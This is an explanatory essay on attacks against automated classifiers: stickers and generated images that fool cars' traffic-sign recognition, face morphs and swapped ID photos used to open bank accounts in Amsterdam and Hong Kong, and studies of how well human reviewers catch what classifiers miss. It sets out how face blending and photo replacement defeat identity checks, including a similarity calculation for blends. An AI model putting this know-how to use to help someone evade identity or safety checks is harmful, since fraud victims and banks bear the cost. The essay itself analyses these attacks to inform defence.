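Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The other four attacks on that function failed. No attack worked on any of the other four functions, including the six tried on the same car's recognition of speed limits. The average of 6.67% therefore describes none of the cars well.

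With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail in all three runs about one time in twenty, and one that worked 37% of the time would succeed in all three equally often. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to recognise the sign during each run, and that no combination gave mixed results. That makes it less likely that the results were due to chance, but all the runs took place in bright sunshine on the same car park roof, at 5 mph. The results could differ at dusk or at normal speed.

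They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory of signs is one important reason for the failures. They parked each car, put a sign in view for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically stops tracking it within three seconds after it disappears.

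A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once during its approach. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. If *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ are the chances of hiding the sign at each of *n* independent moments, and *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ the chances of faking one, then:

chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach = *h*₁ · *h*₂ · … · *h*ₙ

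chance of faking a sign at least once = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

With ten moments and the same chance at each, the results are very lopsided:

| Success at each moment | Passes in which the real sign stays hidden | Passes in which the car registers a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost none | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost all |
| 99% | 90% | almost all |

Researchers had usually reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, a measure that doesn't show this difference. Wang and colleagues recalculated the white-box results with memory included, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph. RP₂'s success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The attack had worked almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with a memory would very probably notice the sign.

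The outcomes at different moments are not independent, since the sticker, the camera and the light stay the same throughout an approach. If the outcome at one moment completely determined the others, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would hide the sign in 90% of passes, and one that works 10% of the time would fake a sign in only 10%. Real figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table.

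The calculation also suggests that the car park test was unusually hard for the attacker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the car has one chance per second to recognise the sign, an attack that works 90% of the time would hide the sign for the whole approach in about 10% of slow passes but 66% of fast ones. A car that recognises a stop sign at the last moment may also fail to stop in time. At 30 mph it needs about 13 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction time. Wang and colleagues would count an attack as a failure if the sign appeared on the display 8 metres before the junction, but a car travelling at 30 mph could not stop within that distance.

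Memory also can't explain which cars resisted. The one car that showed no memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. The car whose stop-sign recognition failed had a memory, so the two successful attacks must have worked whenever detection mattered. Differences between the cars' classifiers and the substitutes probably mattered at least as much as memory. Memory is a good reason to expect hiding to be difficult in general, but the 28 failures are not strong evidence that it has this effect.

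### Making a sign appear

A year later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, reported a success rate of 97% on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to make pictures, in the style of logos or street art, that a classifier misclassifies as road signs, rather than altering or hiding existing signs. One picture made a car display a 5 km/h speed limit, and another made a car display a warning of children crossing.

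The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from commercial cars, while Ma and colleagues tried to fake them. Faking is much easier than hiding if a car keeps a sign in memory after recognising it once. The best evidence that this difference matters comes from SIB, an attack with a hiding version and a faking version. In a white-box test, the hiding version looked about three times as effective as the faking version when judged by video frames. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, however, they estimated success rates of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. Against unfamiliar classifiers, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

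Memory can't explain the whole gap between 6.67% and 97%, because Ma and colleagues also had a better attack. In a digital test on eight classifiers, their pictures worked 82.7% of the time on average. The faking version of SIB averaged 17.0%, because it worked 98.6% of the time on the classifier it was designed for but mostly less than 5% of the time on others. Neither study tested equally good hiding and faking attacks on the same cars, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to memory and how much to the better attack.

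The 97% success rate also rests on few runs. Ma and colleagues drove past each arrangement ten times, on a sunny afternoon, and cleared the car's memory between runs. If the 97% came from 29 successes in 30 passes, for example, a true success rate below about 85% under those conditions would be unlikely. Because the tests covered only two cars, they provide little evidence of how many other models are vulnerable. Physical tests on research classifiers varied the distance, angle, light and type of sign, and the average success rate was 83.3%.

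People were less likely than the cars to detect a sign in the pictures, though the pictures did stand out. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

The harm the attack could cause depends on how the car uses the sign. A false speed limit is a nuisance if the car only displays it, but could lead to a rear-end collision on a motorway if the car adjusts its speed to match. The researchers watched the display and did not measure whether the cars slowed down. In a simulator, a self-driving system stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. Older attacks never made it stop, mainly because it recognised their pictures too late.

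Manufacturers can't solve both problems just by changing how long a car remembers a sign or how easily it accepts one. Suppose a car had to recognise a sign at five of ten independent moments, rather than just one, before accepting it. An attack that fakes a sign 10% of the time at each moment would then succeed in about 0.2% of passes instead of 65%, but an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in 99.8% of passes instead of 35%. A second source of information would help more, such as a map that could show that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is implausible. For 12 of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the cars combine the camera with anything else.

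Filters that look for suspicious patterns have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues' attack still worked 83% of the time against one filter they tested. Another filter cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the classifier then recognised only 4% of genuine signs.

### Failures without an attacker

Cars also make mistakes in ordinary scenes. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis after one drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo said the taxi had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. It recalled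 its software that December, after reports of similar incidents in Texas.

These cases are evidence about robustness, since a road classifier should work in glare, in dust and at awkward angles. They don't provide a failure rate, because investigations start from crashes and complaints, and nobody counts how often the same software worked correctly in glare. It can also be hard to tell whether a car's software failed to detect an object or detected it and responded badly. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that there is a defect.

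These crashes are weaker evidence about security. An attacker could also exploit a condition that blinds a camera by accident, for example by waiting for low sun. But nobody in these cases was searching for the classifier's weaknesses, so the crashes don't show how it would respond to a picture designed to fool it. Fixing accidental failures may not prevent deliberate ones, so a car that has never had an accident in bad weather could still be easy to fool with a poster. Similarly, adversarial training, which is meant to protect against deliberate attacks, made some image classifiers worse in fog.

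Baggage scanners have a longer record of performing differently in service than in tests. In the 1990s, the CTX-5000 SP, a certified explosives scanner, raised significantly more false alarms at airports than in its certification tests, according to the US National Academies. Passengers' bags may simply have been harder to screen than the test bags.

Missed threats are harder to count than false alarms, because staff have to deal with each false alarm. *Air Cargo Security*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a field trial of a CT scanner for air cargo by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). GAO concluded that without another way to measure the probability of detection, TSA would lack the data to judge whether the scanner met TSA's standard in the field.

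## How have criminals beaten automated face checks?

Researchers carried out the attacks on cars and baggage scanners, but criminals have beaten face checks at banks many times, and police and prosecutors have described how. The criminals altered one of the two pictures being compared until the faces really were alike, so they rarely had to make the software misjudge them.

### Three checks that depend on each other

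A full remote identity check, of the kind banks use to open accounts online, has three parts:

1. The document check reads the name, number and dates from the document and looks for signs of forgery.
2. The face match compares the photograph on the document with the applicant's selfie.
3. The test for a live person, often called liveness detection, looks for signs that the selfie comes from someone in front of the camera and not from a printed picture, a mask or a prepared video.

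For the face match, a neural network turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. For two faces with lists *u* and *v*:

similarity = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ

Two identical pictures score 1, and pictures of two unrelated people typically score near 0. The software accepts a pair that scores above some threshold, say 0.4. The threshold can't be very high, because an honest customer may have aged ten years since their passport photograph was taken.

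A face match is evidence only that two pictures look like the same person. To confirm that the applicant is the person named on the document, the bank also needs an unaltered document and a selfie of the applicant's real face. If either is fake, the bank can accept an impostor even when the face match works as designed.

Blending two faces exploits the room that the threshold leaves. Let *s* be the similarity between two people. A picture whose list lies exactly halfway between theirs has a similarity to each of them of

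√((1 + *s*) / 2)

For two unrelated people (*s* = 0), that is about 0.71, well above 0.4. This is the highest score a single picture can get against both people at once. Real blends will usually score lower, because mixing two photographs doesn't exactly average the two lists, but they can score well below 0.71 and still exceed 0.4.

### 47 accounts at ABN AMRO

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO let customers open an account with a photo of an identity document and a selfie. In March 2026, prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court that a man had opened 46 accounts in other people's names using doctored images of his own face. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, some of the documents came from social media and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their identity document when asked. iProov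 (2026), a company that sells face checks, describes the selfies as deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI) that resembled the victims' passport photos.

The scheme went on for months, and criminals used the accounts for fraud in which callers pose as bank staff, according to a newspaper report in *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), a page on the Dutch news aggregator Drimble. It came to light because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face, and ABN AMRO then investigated and found the rest. DutchNews.nl does not specify whether an employee or a program noticed the mismatch. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by the security training company Brightside, plausibly credits a human reviewer. Either way, the scheme was discovered because of a careless mistake, and a more careful fraudster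 might have continued for much longer.

The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had produced the images after taking over his computer remotely. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

The court had planned to give judgment on 31 March but, according to iProov, ordered further investigation instead. On 17 June 2026 it sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto's vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for that sentence. NOS put the number of accounts at 47, one more than the number given at the hearing, and dated them all to 2025. According to Drimble's *Celstraf voor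 oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), the man also has to pay the bank just over €13,000. Prosecutors had requested €6,240.

iProov argues that a good test for a live person would have stopped him. That may be right, but iProov sells such tests, and it acknowledges that public reports don't explain how the selfies reached the bank. If he uploaded still pictures, even a modest test might have been enough. A test is harder to design against injection, in which an attacker feeds prepared video directly into the software and bypasses the camera.

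Two other controls might have worked without judging whether any one selfie was real. The bank could have asked applicants to use a phone to read the chip that many passports and identity cards contain. A fraudster who has only a copy of the document can't present the chip. The bank could also have compared the selfies with each other, since they all contained part of the same man's face. If he made two selfies by blending his face equally with those of two unrelated victims, the selfies would have a similarity of 0.5, enough to match at a threshold of 0.4. But in a bank with a million customers, a program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 would link each honest applicant to about ten other people, so the bank would need a stricter threshold and might then miss some blends.

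### Lost identity cards in Hong Kong

In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 identity cards reported as lost to make 44 applications for bank accounts. Banks accepted 30 of the applications. AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025), reproducing a South China Morning Post report, quotes the police as saying that the group had used AI to merge a scammer's face with the one on the card in half of the successful applications. In the other half, police said, it had replaced the cardholder's photo with the scammer's. The scammer then uploaded a selfie.

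In the 15 or so cases with a replaced photo, both pictures showed the scammer, so the face-matching program correctly reported a match. A better program would have reported it with even higher confidence. The failure was in the document check, which missed the replaced photo.

iProov describes this as the same technique that fooled ABN AMRO, but the difference matters for the defence. In Amsterdam the man altered his selfies to resemble the document holders. In Hong Kong the group altered the documents to resemble the scammers, who could then use their own faces. A scammer sitting in front of the camera would pass even a perfect test for a live person.

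The banks had nothing independent to compare the cards with. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, said banks cannot verify the faces of all Hongkongers (Jess Ma, *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications*). A fake card and a fake name can still match, so experts advised banks to verify new customers through a government platform. An up-to-date list of lost cards should also have stopped the applications, however good the pictures were, because the owners had declared the cards lost in 2023 and 2024.

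Police say the group used the accounts to obtain HK$860,000 in loans and card purchases and to launder more than HK$1.2 million. Another group did far more damage with fewer accounts. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it combined its members' facial features with photos on lost cards (South China Morning Post, 2025). The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that the group made 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, and that about HK$190 million in criminal proceeds passed through 18 accounts. The harm from a missed impostor evidently depends much more on how the account is used, and how soon the bank notices, than on the number of accounts.

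### One passport for two people

Border checks have a similar weakness, because many countries have let passport applicants supply their own photograph. An applicant can submit a morph, which is a blend of their own face and an accomplice's. If the official accepts the likeness, the state issues a genuine passport that matches both people. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) showed that commercial face-recognition software would accept both. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! said it had obtained a real passport with a photograph that blended an activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief.

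Document and liveness checks don't help much, because the passport is authentic, including the state's digital signature on the chip, and the accomplice at the border gate is a live person. The remaining options are to detect the morph or to keep it out of the passport.

Some morph-detection programs look for traces of blending in the passport photo alone. Others compare it with a photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border gate, and look for features that belong to someone else. NIST, which tests such software, reported in August 2025 guidance that single-photo programs sometimes detected every morph if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall to well under 40%. Programs that compared two photos were more consistent, detecting 72% to 90% of morphs.

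The first result resembles adversarial training, which also helps mainly against the kinds of change it covered. An agency can't choose which morphing software criminals use, so the figure for unfamiliar software is probably the better guide. Even the higher figures would be hard to use in a passport office. Suppose 100 of a million applications contain a morph, and a program detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest photos. Officials would have to find 80 morphs among about 10,000 flagged applications, and a good morph may be hard to see.

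Prevention looks more promising than detection. Since May 2025, Germany has required digital photos for passports and identity cards. Applicants have the photo taken at the government office or by a registered photographer, who sends it to the authorities through a secure connection. In Sweden, the police take the photo when someone applies. Applicants never handle the file in either system, so they can't blend their photo with someone else's. A dishonest photographer could still cheat under the German system, and older photos will stay in circulation for years because an adult's German passport is normally valid for ten.

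### Do real attackers need the mathematics?

None of these criminals seems to have used the attacks that dominate research on adversarial examples. Most white-box attacks rely on calculating a gradient, which shows how to change each input to do the most damage to a classifier's answer. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics instead, because they want to make money at low cost and have to get past a whole system, not just one model. They examined phishing websites that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. On this view, researchers should describe attackers by their costs and aims, and security staff have reasonably given gradient-based attacks a low priority.

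In the first Hong Kong case, half of the successes came from replacing one photograph with another, which requires no knowledge of the bank's classifier. At ABN AMRO, the man apparently blended faces with ready-made software. iProov reports that officers found chat logs in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get around the bank's security. Brightside says he used the chatbot for planning and not to make the images.

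These attacks take the criminal little effort, but the technology behind them is complex. Face-swapping software is a neural network that somebody trained by computing gradients, and the user only has to supply the pictures. A developer could package a mathematical attack on face matching in the same way, and a market for such tools already exists. Brightside cites reporting by MIT Technology Review on about two dozen Telegram channels that sold stolen biometric data, deepfake generators and software for feeding fake video into identity checks. Criminals who buy a tool don't need to know how it works, so the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues is a weak reason to expect criminals to keep using today's methods after banks have blocked them.

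The cases are also a biased sample. Police described what their investigations found, and the ABN AMRO investigation began with an obvious mistake. An attack that left no visible trace would be less likely to appear in a court report. The cases are therefore strong evidence that simple methods are enough to get past some banks, but only weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

The first conclusion is more useful to a bank. A test that only lets the attacker change each pixel of a selfie by a few brightness steps would not cover any of the methods described here. In the notation used earlier, *S*(*x*) should contain selfies blended with the victim's face, documents with a different photograph, and genuine documents used by someone other than their owner.

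### How many attempts fail?

To calculate the detection rate of a face check, a bank needs three numbers:

detection rate = *c* / (*c* + *k* + *u*)

Here *c* is the number of impostors the check stopped, *k* is the number it admitted who were later discovered, and *u* is the number it admitted who remain undiscovered. The ABN AMRO case gives a value of 47 for *k* but no values for *c* or *u*. If the bank had stopped 5,000 similar attempts and missed no others, its detection rate would be about 99%. If it had stopped 20, the rate would be about 30%, or lower if there were undiscovered accounts.

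Hong Kong police have been unusually open about failed attempts. Besides the two groups already described, they arrested six people in 2023 who had used stolen identity cards and face-swapping software. According to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*, the group submitted up to 90 loan applications, and lenders granted four.

| Group | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
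|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, arrests in 2023 | up to 90 | 4 | about 4% |
| Bank accounts, arrests in April 2025 | 44 | 30 | 68% |
| Accounts at banks and payment platforms, arrests in October 2025 | 23 | 19 | 83% |

The rows aren't comparable, so they don't show that face checks became much worse in two years or that deepfakes became much better, although deepfakes did improve. A lender can refuse a loan because of the applicant's income or debts, whatever the face check finds. Only some of the 90 applications are known to have involved face-swapping. The South China Morning Post reported at least 20, and Biometric Update's *Deepfake image scams rise; experts say better detection needed for darker skin* reports that one of those succeeded, for HK$70,000. The same group also opened 54 bank accounts with the stolen cards, which suggests that accounts were much easier to get than loans.

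The 68% and 83% figures also don't estimate how often an average impostor gets through. A group that failed at every bank would have no accounts to launder money with, and police would have less reason to investigate it. That makes the known groups look more successful than a typical one. Groups that nobody has caught are missing too, and they may be the most successful of all. The published cases don't show which of these opposing biases is larger.

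Discovery can also take a long time. The group that opened 19 accounts stopped in April 2025, but TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) dates the arrests to October, more than a year after the group started. A bank that counted its known impostors before the arrests would have undercounted the real number.

iProov, a supplier, reports that injection attacks on iPhones and similar devices rose 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Without the earlier number of attacks, readers can't tell how large the threat is, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Brightside, although it also has something to sell, sensibly advises readers to treat such numbers as indicating only the direction of change.

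A lack of known cases is equally hard to interpret. In April 2024 a Dutch member of parliament asked the finance minister about a news report of hackers who copied people's faces to empty their bank accounts. The minister replied that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). That answer may well have been correct, but it concerned one incident, and the ABN AMRO accounts date from the following year.

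## Does human review catch what the classifier misses?

Human review can catch what the classifier misses, but people usually review only the cases it flags, so they never see a successful evasion. When they review every case, they overlook many of the threats the classifier missed and dismiss many of its correct alarms. Luck can help, as when a careless mistake exposed the fraudulent accounts at ABN AMRO.

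### Which cases people see

Let *d* be the classifier's detection rate for some kind of illicit case, and *h* the share of the flagged ones that reviewers confirm. Suppose reviewers also look at a share *q* of the cleared cases, and recognise a share *m* of the illicit ones among them. Then:

detection rate of the whole system = *d·h* + (1 − *d*)·*q·m*

If people review only flagged cases, *q* is zero and the system can't detect more than the classifier does. Review is still useful for removing false alarms, but every correct alarm that a reviewer dismisses lowers the detection rate. If a smuggler finds a way to bring *d* close to zero, the detection rate is roughly *q·m*, so it depends almost entirely on how often people review cleared cases and how well they do it.

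According to the WTO, analysts at the Lithuanian border used to review every X-ray image themselves. They have half an hour per train, or 30 seconds a wagon if they examine all 60 or so. Now that DIRVA ranks the wagons, they can spend more time on some than on others. The table compares four hypothetical ways of dividing the half hour, for a wagon whose smuggler has managed to get it a low score.

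| How analysts spend the half hour | Chance that they look at the wagon | Time they give it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every wagon | 100% | 30 seconds |
| 3 minutes on each of the top ten | 0% | none |
| 2 minutes on each of the top ten, the rest shared equally | 100% | 12 seconds |
| 3 minutes on each of the top eight and on two others picked at random | about 4% | 3 minutes, if picked |

Suppose a three-minute look finds the contraband 60% of the time. Random review then catches this wagon only about 2% of the time, so a 12-second glance at every wagon would catch it more often unless such a glance almost never found the contraband. But if a smuggler sends one such wagon a week for a year, there is a 70% chance that random review will catch at least one. Random review also gives the service a fair sample of what its ranking misses, which glances can't do.

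### How people decide what to trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Telling reviewers how accurate the classifier is might prevent it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how people use such figures. They recruited 1,994 people online to predict whether participants in 40 speed dates wanted to meet again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers told some people that the model's accuracy on past data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

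People told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation between people in how often they switched. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

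Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In one, with 757 people, those told the model was 90% accurate still trusted it more than those told 60% after seeing it get everything right, but there was no significant difference after they had seen it score 55%. In the other, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected trust whether people were told the model was 50% or 90% accurate.

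So people do correct their trust when they get good feedback. The participants were not professionals, and predicting speed dates differs greatly from customs work. The larger problem is that reviewers rarely get such feedback. Yin and colleagues showed people a score that counted every kind of error. A customs officer who opens only flagged containers sees the false alarms but never learns about the misses, so the classifier's alarms will look unreliable and its clearances perfect.

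Reviewers also accept more errors when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check annotations suggested by AI. People who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to report them. Those who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and paying for good performance again had no consistent effect. A bank probably gets fewer corrections if its analysts must write a justification for overruling the software but not for agreeing with it.

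### Screeners who ignore correct alarms

Airport screeners are the best-studied professionals in this position. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 of them on simulated X-ray images of cabin baggage. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas, and the screeners decided whether to send the bag for a search. The researchers tried three versions of the detector, with these results from CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021):

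| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, but they did not always follow the right ones. Although they followed correct alarms more often than false ones, with the typical detector they still dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Bare explosives lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless lump of organic material.

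Precision is probably lower at a real checkpoint, where only 1% to 2% of images show explosives, even counting the test images that airports mix in. At 2%, the typical detector would have a precision of about 8%. A newer scanner with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would reach about 25%. When precision is below 50%, CASRA recommends that airports either instruct screeners to send every flagged bag for a search or have the machine do so automatically.

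A later experiment shows how much this could help. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) analysed the decisions of 98 screeners who looked for guns, knives and bombs inside laptops and other electrical devices. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. One group saw the devices in separate trays and another inside packed bags. The last two rows of the table apply the formula above to the first two, and the final row assumes that a search always finds the bomb.

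| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners confirmed | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs found if every alarm led to a search | 85% | 80% |

The detector alone would have found 75%, so letting screeners dismiss its alarms made detection much worse. The screeners also cleared around nine tenths of its false alarms, which spares passengers and staff many unnecessary searches. Whether that benefit justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm a miss can do, and for bombs it clearly doesn't.

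### When the machine raises no alarm

In the same experiment, screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the detector. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group looking for bombs in bags without a detector, so some of the 82% may reflect how hard those bombs were to see.

The experiment on misplaced alarms mentioned earlier, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), provides newer and more encouraging evidence. The detector again flagged 75% of the bombs, but this time none were hidden inside electronics, and the screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs. To reach that total, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed, even if they confirmed every one it flagged. These figures may be slightly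 high, because the researchers excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, and airports employ weak screeners too.

Screeners therefore caught most of what the machine missed when they knew what to look for and could see it. In the 2020 study, they found 79% to 88% of complete bombs with each of the three detectors, including the one that flagged only 21%. A smuggler trying to evade both the classifier and the screener will choose something hard for both to detect, such as a bare explosive or a device inside a crowded bag.

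An alarm can also draw attention away from a different threat. In the 2025 experiment, the share of knives that screeners found was about 8 percentage points lower when the explosives detector sometimes marked a harmless object in the same bag. An attacker could exploit this, since triggering a false alarm might be easier than suppressing a real one.

Detection aids don't always help professionals. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared how well 30 certified screeners and 31 students found guns and knives. The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners', although the screeners followed its advice more often. Half of the images contained a weapon, so the results are weak evidence of how either group would perform at a checkpoint where weapons are rare.

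### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets in some studies where at most one image in ten contained a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as targets become rarer, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

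Training doesn't remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners did better, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players detected the rarest items very poorly. Players have less reason than screeners to be careful, but also less reason to be bored.

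A good classifier makes this problem worse for anyone who checks its clearances. In the example of a million customs declarations, one in 200 was illicit, but among those the classifier cleared, only about one in 3,800 was. An officer could review cleared declarations for weeks without finding anything, and would probably pay less and less attention.

Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, and they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn.

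Many airports use a related method called threat image projection, which inserts recorded images of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that the frequent feedback may also help by keeping screeners motivated. Customs services and banks could do something similar with fake declarations and applications, but this would keep reviewers alert mainly to the kinds of fraud included in the fakes.

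### Can people recognise an altered face?

A reviewer of identity checks has a harder task than a baggage screener, because a good fake may have no visible flaws. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who received some training and were told after each answer whether it was right, reached 59%.

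People with an exceptional memory for faces are somewhat better at spotting AI-generated ones. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues found that, without training, these people identified 41% of the generated faces, compared with 31% for people with ordinary abilities. Among people who had first spent about five minutes learning to spot typical flaws, such as odd hairlines or teeth, the figures were 64% and 51%. The training will lose value as image generators stop making those mistakes.

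Morphs more closely resemble the frauds in Hong Kong and Amsterdam. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. When one photograph was an equal blend of the person in the other and someone else, people who had no warning accepted it 68% of the time. Those given a warning and brief guidance accepted it 21% of the time. But those morphs had visible flaws. When Kramer, Mireku and colleagues used better ones in *Face morphing attacks* (2019), people made many errors, training did not help, and a simple computer model did better than the participants.

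A bank reviewer who looks only at the same two pictures as the software therefore adds little protection against a skilled forger. The reviewer can still notice things the software may not check, such as twenty applicants photographed in the same kitchen.

### Does requiring human review make matters worse?

Laws and internal policies often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. His argument has three steps:

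1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's errors, but most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably.
2. An agency can nevertheless point to the human overseer as a safeguard, which makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial to use.
3. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer, who had little chance of preventing it.

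The airport experiments support the first step, but not as fully as Green's conclusion requires, because screeners found most of the bombs that were visible to them. The second step is a claim about institutions and is harder to test. It would be wrong if agencies would adopt the same algorithms even without an oversight rule, because then weak oversight would be better than none. But the incentive is real. The bank, for example, can truthfully say that a person decides about every suspicious payment.

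The best reply to Green comes from a case he discusses himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect see a computer-generated risk score for each case. For a time, a software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault, so removing the staff would have let more errors through.

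Those staff had heard the caller's account, which the algorithm had not used, and they had the authority to disagree with the score. Both conditions are often missing elsewhere. The fault was also an accident, and nobody had designed the calls to mislead both the staff and the algorithm, so the case is weaker evidence about how well reviewers catch fraud.

Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. The disagreement is therefore much smaller than it first appears. Successful human review differs from failed review mostly in whether reviewers have evidence of their own, enough time, and the right kind of authority.

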